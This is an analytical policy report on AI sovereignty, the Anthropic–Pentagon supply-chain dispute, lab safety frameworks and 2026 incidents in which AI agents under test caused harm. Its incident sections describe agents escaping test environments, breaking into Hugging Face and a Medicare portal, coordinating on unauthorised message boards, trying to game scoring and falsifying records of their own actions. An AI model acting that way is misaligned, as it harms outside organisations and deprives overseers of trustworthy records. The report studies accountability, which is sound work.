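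Trading dependence on a foreign lab for dependence on foreign chips can still be worthwhile, because a chip cutoff takes much longer to do harm. Users lost access to Fable within hours. If the US banned chip exports to Britain tomorrow, Isambard-AI would keep running, and the harm would build up over several years as the chips aged and Britain could not replace them. Britain could use that time to negotiate or find another supplier. A "sovereign" project that runs open weights on American chips at home therefore still reduces dependence.

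A project that only offers an American company's closed model from a local data centre does much less to reduce dependence on the United States. Data may stay in the country, but the export rules still apply to the model. In June customers lost access on every cloud platform at once, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not on the companies hosting its models.

Some states treat dependence on foreign AI companies as a step toward building their own industries. *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and argues that competition over AI drives governments to build their own capacity. Countries with young AI industries bargain with foreign companies over market access, hoping to use foreign money and technology to develop those industries. On this view, bargaining with a lab could eventually make a state stronger.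 But much of Wang's evidence consists of official speeches, strategies and new institutions, which show that governments are trying to build capacity but not whether they are succeeding. For now, Woodward and Rogoyski see no state other than the US and China on a credible path to independent frontier models, and even those two rely on foreign suppliers for their most advanced chips.

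## What happens when a government relies on a lab it is in dispute with?

A government that runs a model on systems it controls is safe from a sudden cutoff, but it can still have a dispute with the model's developer. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had one with Anthropic in early 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two uses. By autumn the department had stopped using Claude, and two federal courts had disagreed about whether it could declare the company a risk to national security.

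### How Claude entered military systems

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By November, Anthropic had partnered with Palantir, whose data-analysis software the military uses widely, and Amazon's cloud division. Both had security approvals that Anthropic lacked, so agencies could get Claude through suppliers they knew. From March 2025 the defence department also used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out much of this history.

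The department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these prohibitions. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it. Unlike with Fable, Anthropic therefore had little control over the current model, though it could withhold the next one.

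### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that legislators had not anticipated AI when they wrote surveillance law. For example, an agency that lawfully holds millions of location records could never employ enough analysts to track everyone in them, but a model might do it cheaply.

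The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered on 9 January 2026 that every AI contract permit any lawful use. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The department had already arranged to use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, which gave him reason to feel confident.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the government to use, even though the second implied that the government needed it.

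Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on social media that he was ordering the supply-chain designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Defense Department, without the restrictions Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater".

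### Two laws, one supplier

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Both let officials exclude a supplier whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or manipulation, but they differ in whom they cover and which court reviews a designation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
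| Effect on defence contractors | No Anthropic products in work on national-security systems | No Anthropic as a subcontractor on work for the department |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Outcome by late November 2026 | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld (25 September), with a request for rehearing pending |

Neither law went as far as Hegseth's post. According to the post, a company that writes radar software for the Navy and payroll software for supermarkets could not buy Claude at all. The statutes might require the company to keep Claude out of the radar work, but it could still use Claude for the payroll software. Contractors also have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

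The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the wider ban. By then the ban had alarmed Anthropic's customers, and more than a hundred had contacted the company.

The government had not previously used these powers against an American firm over a contract dispute. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls the designation under § 3252 unprecedented. Congress created that power in 2010 because it feared that counterfeit parts and malicious code could enter military networks through global supply chains. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Officials can exclude a contractor without the usual hearing, and Lin explains that this is probably because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no constitutional right to one. Anthropic had that right,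 and it had stated its objections openly.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post. Under her injunction, the department could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

The second designation stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it while considering *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court did not yet decide whether the designation was lawful. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, and thought the interference would be worse.

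On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misapplied § 3252. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. In court the government offered no evidence that this was possible and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had also complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet he wrote "I think we are very close here" when he emailed Amodei a draft contract on 4 March, the day after the formal designation.

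A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252 but saw no requirement of hostile intent in § 4713. The majority reasoned that a model that might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths, whatever its developer intended. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that § 4713 also required malice.

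The statutes' different wording explains only part of the disagreement. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit majority found no connection between the designation it reviewed and Anthropic's advocacy, and attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term. The two courts reviewed separate designations, but Hegseth signed both on the same day, over the same dispute.

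Lin's account of the motive is more convincing. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons for the designation, and it is hard to explain why Michael was close to a deal with a company he considered a saboteur.

The majority also had little evidence that Claude might fail the military. It cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers. Lin's account suggests this was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority also relied on Anthropic's supposed objection to a military operation. In Lin's account, one executive had questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

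The majority's broader worry is sound, though. A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and no contract can guarantee that the model will comply. The department tests each new Claude model before installing it, but a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But every lab's models carry this risk, including OpenAI's. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that officials could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with government operations.

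On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. That prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

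For now, Anthropic's victory in California does not protect its defence business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep contractors at risk.

### How long the exit took

The time a customer needs to leave a supplier is a rough measure of its dependence. Some civilian agencies left Anthropic quickly. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

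The Defense Department took much longer. On 5 March it gave its staff 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products, though Mondaq gives a final deadline of 30 September. In September the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse battlefield information. The exit therefore took between six and seven months. The difference probably reflects how each agency used Claude. An office can switch to another chatbot fairly easily, but replacing a model inside military software means testing everything that relies on it.

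The war with Iran began within hours of OpenAI's deal, while Claude was still in the department's systems. The D.C. Circuit cited the war as a reason not to make the department keep an unwanted supplier, even though the department's own timetable kept Claude available for months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that officials were contradicting themselves by requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it.

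Anthropic also had little ability to check how the military used Claude during the war. In June an interviewer asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in connection with a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. He said Anthropic did not know, and that such a use would not have broken either of its prohibitions.

Still, the department had a fairly easy exit. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier and couldn't switch off the models already installed. A hostile supplier running its model on its own servers could have done far more damage in six months.

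### Who should set the limits?

The department's best argument is that democratic institutions should set the limits on what the military does. Congress and the courts decide what it may lawfully do, and voters can replace the politicians who command it but not Anthropic's managers. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, a commander would have to know whose model he was using before he knew what he could do with it. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Such a call would be impractical during a missile attack.

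In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the department. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor becoming essential to a military mission and then reserving control over lawful uses of its product.

This is a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms, but a poor one for the designation. The department could have ended the contract, and Lin noted that nobody disputed its right to choose another supplier. The department told her that ending its own contracts would not keep Anthropic out of other contractors' work. She replied that Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to have ways to deal with it.

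The strongest argument for Anthropic is that a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and may explain its refusal in public. If the government can punish a company for explaining itself, other companies will keep quiet about their models' weaknesses, and officials will learn less about what they are buying. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the Constitution, the lawyer would not answer yes or no. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among the former security officials who supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

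These positions are more compatible than they seem. The department can insist on its terms, Anthropic can refuse them, and the two can stop working together. They went to court over the penalty the government added.

But Anthropic's terms were also a weak way to protect the public. They stopped protecting anyone from surveillance by the military once the department could use OpenAI's models without them. Only Congress can set a limit that applies whichever model the department buys. The department's assurance that it will use AI only lawfully also depends on Congress, because it gives little protection where the law hasn't caught up, and the department's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful.

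### Bargaining with and without a rival

The department could leave Anthropic because it had rival suppliers, but it could not make Anthropic drop its two prohibitions. Anthropic lost the customer, and the department did nearly as well as if Anthropic had agreed, because it could get what it wanted elsewhere. The dispute is therefore evidence against the claim that governments must bargain with labs on the labs' terms, at least for a rich government with several labs competing for its business.

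If the department could buy from another lab, it is less clear why it also punished Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. That would have been a useful warning to other labs, because Hegseth's many other vendors would have been no help to him if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two prohibitions. Such a united refusal was plausible, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though only in a personal capacity.

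The designation made refusal much more expensive. Anthropic put a contract worth at most $200 million at risk by refusing the department's terms. It estimated that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, at least ten times the value of the contract. Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a high figure, and Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers. The D.C. Circuit also noted signs that the publicity had brought the company new business. But a smaller lab without Anthropic's other customers might have accepted the terms.

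Events in April give some idea of what happens when the lab has no rival. For about a month, no other lab's model matched Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber range. On 17 April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. News reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. The department was still removing Claude at the time. Lin's injunction had lifted Trump's ban on the company but didn't oblige anyone to seek out Mythos, and officials wanted it because they could not get an equivalent model from OpenAI.

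Even so, Anthropic could not dictate terms, because the government still had other ways to hurt the company while needing its product. Anthropic gave government partners access and put substantial resources into securing critical software at no cost to national-security customers. But the designation under § 4713 stayed in place, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export licensing on the company's newest models.

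The Defense Production Act remains the obvious tool against a lab with no rival, but Hegseth never used it. The government might be able to use it to make a company deliver a model it had already built. It would be much harder to force the company's researchers to retrain the model for a task they opposed, especially if the best of them could resign and work elsewhere. If a future model like Mythos kept its lead for a year instead of a month, the department would have to accept the developer's limits, try to force it to cooperate, or do without the model.

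## Who is held to account when AI agents under test cause harm?

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a many-step task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders. By Bovens's test, a lab is held to account if it must explain itself, face questions and risk consequences. OpenAI, which has the most known incidents, explained a great deal, though often late, and politicians in Washington and Sydney questioned it. Reports up to 1 December mention lawsuits, investigations and an apology, but no fine.

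### Six incidents

The best-documented cases involve Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The table also includes two independent AI research groups, Transluce and Redwood Research, and the security company CrowdStrike.

| Event | When | Who noticed first | When the victim learned | When the public learned | Who investigated | Penalty |
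|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July; of OpenAI's role, 20 July | 16 July; of OpenAI's role, 21 July | Both companies, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research | None reported; lawsuit filed |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian agencies, a taskforce, parliament | None reported; legal review open in October |
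| OpenAI agents use US government websites | Mid-2026 | Transluce | Not given | Late September | Transluce, OpenAI | None reported |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | By July | Not given | Not given | July | Not given | None reported |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | Not given | Not given | By September | Not given | None reported |
| Agents misbehave in AISI's own tests | Late July | Not given | Not given | By 26 August | AISI | None reported |

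The incidents differ in seriousness, and accounts of the same incident can also differ. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes the visits to the websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as break-ins. He says Transluce discovered them and OpenAI had not noticed. According to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, OpenAI says its models read only public information and compromised nothing.

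Much less is public about the other labs' cases. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions that Claude models escaped their test environments and got into three outside organisations. The evidence about Gemini is weaker still. The Ukrainian site bzh.life reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026) that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, but doesn't name the companies.

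### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped their isolated environment and ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live dataset service. They also obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories.

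Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked the company whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, while following up an alert about its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public the day after.

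OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alarm, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI took that system offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

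According to New York Times reporting that Görgen summarises, employees had warned managers months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its new models adequately during tests. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

Most of the damaging facts about the missed alarms come from OpenAI's own report, which is to the company's credit. But OpenAI chose which outsiders could check its account, and it did not ask them to check the part about the missed alarms.

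### What METR could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Their agreement with OpenAI, dated 29 July, limited them to seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI had requested one of the questions.

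The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

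OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. The investigators' private report contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. Invited investigators can therefore get more access than they were first offered, as long as the company keeps agreeing.

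The two reports overlap less than their shared publication date suggests.

| Question | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do to Hugging Face? | Detailed account | Extent of the damage outside the agreement |
| Why did they do it? | Looked for material that would help them pass the test | Mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored |
| What did staff know beforehand? | Lists the alarms and the response | Outside the agreement |
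| Was it part of a pattern? | Calls it an outlier | Outside the agreement |
| Will the repairs work? | Sets out a plan | Outside the agreement |

The outside investigators also found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had shared a message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Falsifying records is more worrying than searching for leaked answers, because a lab relies on those records to find out what its agents have done.

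OpenAI's claim that the attack was an outlier is harder to assess. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The behaviour that led to the attack was therefore not new, though the attack itself may still have been unusually serious.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them, and they say they could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this worry affected some decisions during drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

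METR thinks a thorough investigation needs more access than OpenAI gave it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements, which include running the models involved and searching their training data. At OpenAI, METR could run only one of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its agreement with the company didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained to OpenAI that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The company did choose the investigators, but they still found facts that weren't in OpenAI's report.

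### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal. It retrieved aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

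The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, and OpenAI's notice reached Australia on 10 September, 84 days later, or 83 counting from the Australian date of 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of official emails and texts. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, so the company knew about it for at least 29 days before the notice reached Australia.

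The warning went to a public inbox for security tips at 2:42 am. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. It confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

Officials also wanted to control when the public found out. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without "mutual agreement". OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents overseas, and Görgen notes that it did not include the Medicare breach.

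Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 14 days after OpenAI's email. The government had more excuse for its delay than OpenAI did, because it spent part of that time verifying and closing the weakness. But if OpenAI had written the day after the breach and officials had moved at the same pace, Australians would still have waited two weeks to hear about it.

### The hearing in Sydney

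A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but accepted that it should have warned the victims while its information was still partial. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, according to Kwon, staff did not go directly to ministers because they saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. That explains the choice of inbox but not why OpenAI was silent for four weeks.

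He also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review old records with about 7,000 specialised chips. At that rate, the $10 million annual budget of CAISI, the US testing centre, would last 20 days. So even if OpenAI handed over every record, a public body of that size could check only a sample.

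Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia. The committee had no way to check his claim. Later that month, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites elsewhere, and one sent a false tip about a homicide to police in Philadelphia, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

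The questioning and publicity did coincide with faster reporting. OpenAI had taken 84 days to report one breach, but shortly before the hearing it told the New South Wales government about another within 48 hours. Kwon credited the real-time monitoring of its models that the company had introduced after the summer's incidents. Bad publicity can count as a consequence in Bovens's sense, but it's impossible to separate the effect of the Australian outcry from that of the Hugging Face attack.

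### What the law required labs to report

The most relevant American law was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. Fines can reach $1 million per violation (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, 2026). But the state said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Newsom should not have vetoed an earlier, broader bill.

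In August OpenAI asked California to expand the law so that developers would have to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare one, although a company could argue that aggregate statistics and file names are hardly confidential. Even the maximum fine would be no more than OpenAI spends on two days of its record review.

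SB 53 was meant to generate evidence for later laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the reporting threshold excludes an attack by 700 agents on another company, the state will learn about such events from the news.

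Other duties did not fit these cases well. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it is written for models on the European market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. In September, Australian officials told their minister that the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications. In October, Australia was still considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

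A stock-market listing brings further duties. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. A company selling shares must also describe its risks. Görgen reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus devotes about 80 of its 261 pages to them, including catastrophic risks to humanity.

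These rules protect shareholders, so they leave large gaps for everybody else. An attack that might drive away a lab's biggest customers would probably count as material, but a break-in at an old statistics portal would not, even though one became a national scandal in Australia. A victim also can't learn from a general warning in a prospectus that an agent has been on its server.

### What investigators can compel

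Congress began by asking OpenAI for information. House members requested its internal incident logs by 24 August, and the company supplied only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions and demanded documents by 1 October. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI answered the senators by pointing to its published report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

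A senator's letter has no legal force. A committee can follow it with a legally binding subpoena, but that takes political will. Mother Jones doubted that Hawley's inquiry would lead to real regulation. Hawley will also lose his position as chair in January, when the Democrats take control of the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so the questions may continue after Hawley's investigation ends.

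Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR's assessment did not establish when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's report is better evidence for the charge, because it records that staff traced the June alarm to the test and advised against stopping it. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the agents' message board meant. A committee with a subpoena could ask for the messages staff sent that week.

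In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. It wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly also plans to seek testimony from senior executives. A company that refuses such a demand can end up in court, so the FTC doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill the way METR did.

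The FTC's powers are less suited to punishing what happened. It deals with unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, whereas the direct victims here were a technology company and a foreign government. The commission could argue that a lab misled customers about its safeguards, but it would have to identify a misleading statement. For a first offence under its general powers, it usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. By early October it had not said whether it had found any violation.

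Lawsuits may lead to a penalty sooner. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in the same week as the FTC's demands. A legal advocacy group has also sued the company under California's anti-hacking law. Laws against hacking usually target people who break in knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. A court may therefore have to decide how much a company must know about its agents' behaviour to be held responsible for it.

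### Who holds the evidence?

Labs control much of the evidence, but not all of it. A victim's server logs can show that someone broke in, what they took and sometimes where they came from. Hugging Face used its own records to detect the attack, announce it and publish a technical account. OpenAI found the stolen credentials, so it would probably have contacted Hugging Face even without that announcement, but it would have had more control over what the public heard.

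The Medicare breach is much better evidence for the labs' control. Services Australia had its own logs but did not notice the break-in, so everything that followed depended on OpenAI's email. Australians then obtained a good deal of information. The agency checked OpenAI's account against its logs, ABC News obtained the email, and a request from Senator Fatima Payman led the government to release its correspondence on 23 November. Most of those papers concern how officials handled the breach. They cannot show who at OpenAI knew about it before 12 August or why the company waited.

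Transluce's discovery shows that outsiders can sometimes find an incident before the lab does. But only the lab's records show what an agent was trying to do and how many other organisations it reached. A regulator would also need those records to tell an accident from negligence, since negligence depends on what employees knew and when.

AISI's own incident is a useful comparison because the operator was a public body. Wijk and colleagues link to AISI's incident report when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said AISI's incident was separate from its own. Government testers can evidently lose control of agents too. But British ministers can order AISI to hand over its records, and Parliament can question those ministers about the result, while METR needed OpenAI's permission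 to see anything.

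## Can the labs and their auditors police themselves?

Until a lab releases a frontier model, most of the safety rules it follows are its own. Several labs publish these rules as safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. In September 2026 six technology companies promised President Trump that outsiders would audit their controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed their work since August, apparently without an order from any government. But Anthropic had already withdrawn its main promise to stop, and at both companies insiders make the final decision.

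### How a safety framework works

A framework lists capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities, and the safeguards the company thinks each one requires. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. The matching safeguards include filters on requests, rewards for people who find ways around those filters, and protection of the model's weights against theft. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy.

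Some thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways for a model to cross its threshold for automated AI research. The model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Double speed means two years' progress in one, so if a lab's effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, because computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic must also estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. It reworded the threshold in April and July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

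Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report assessing the dangers, and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without shares in the company who elect some of its directors. The decision needs the approval of the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that rivals' models pose anyway. This exception is sensible because a company under commercial pressure is likely to use that argument.

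The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar structure. A model rated "High" needed safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needed them during development too. An internal safety group advised the company's leaders, who made the decisions. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

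Self-policing can catch small failings. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It now commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the chief executive's decisions were reckless.

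### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 split this promise into two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

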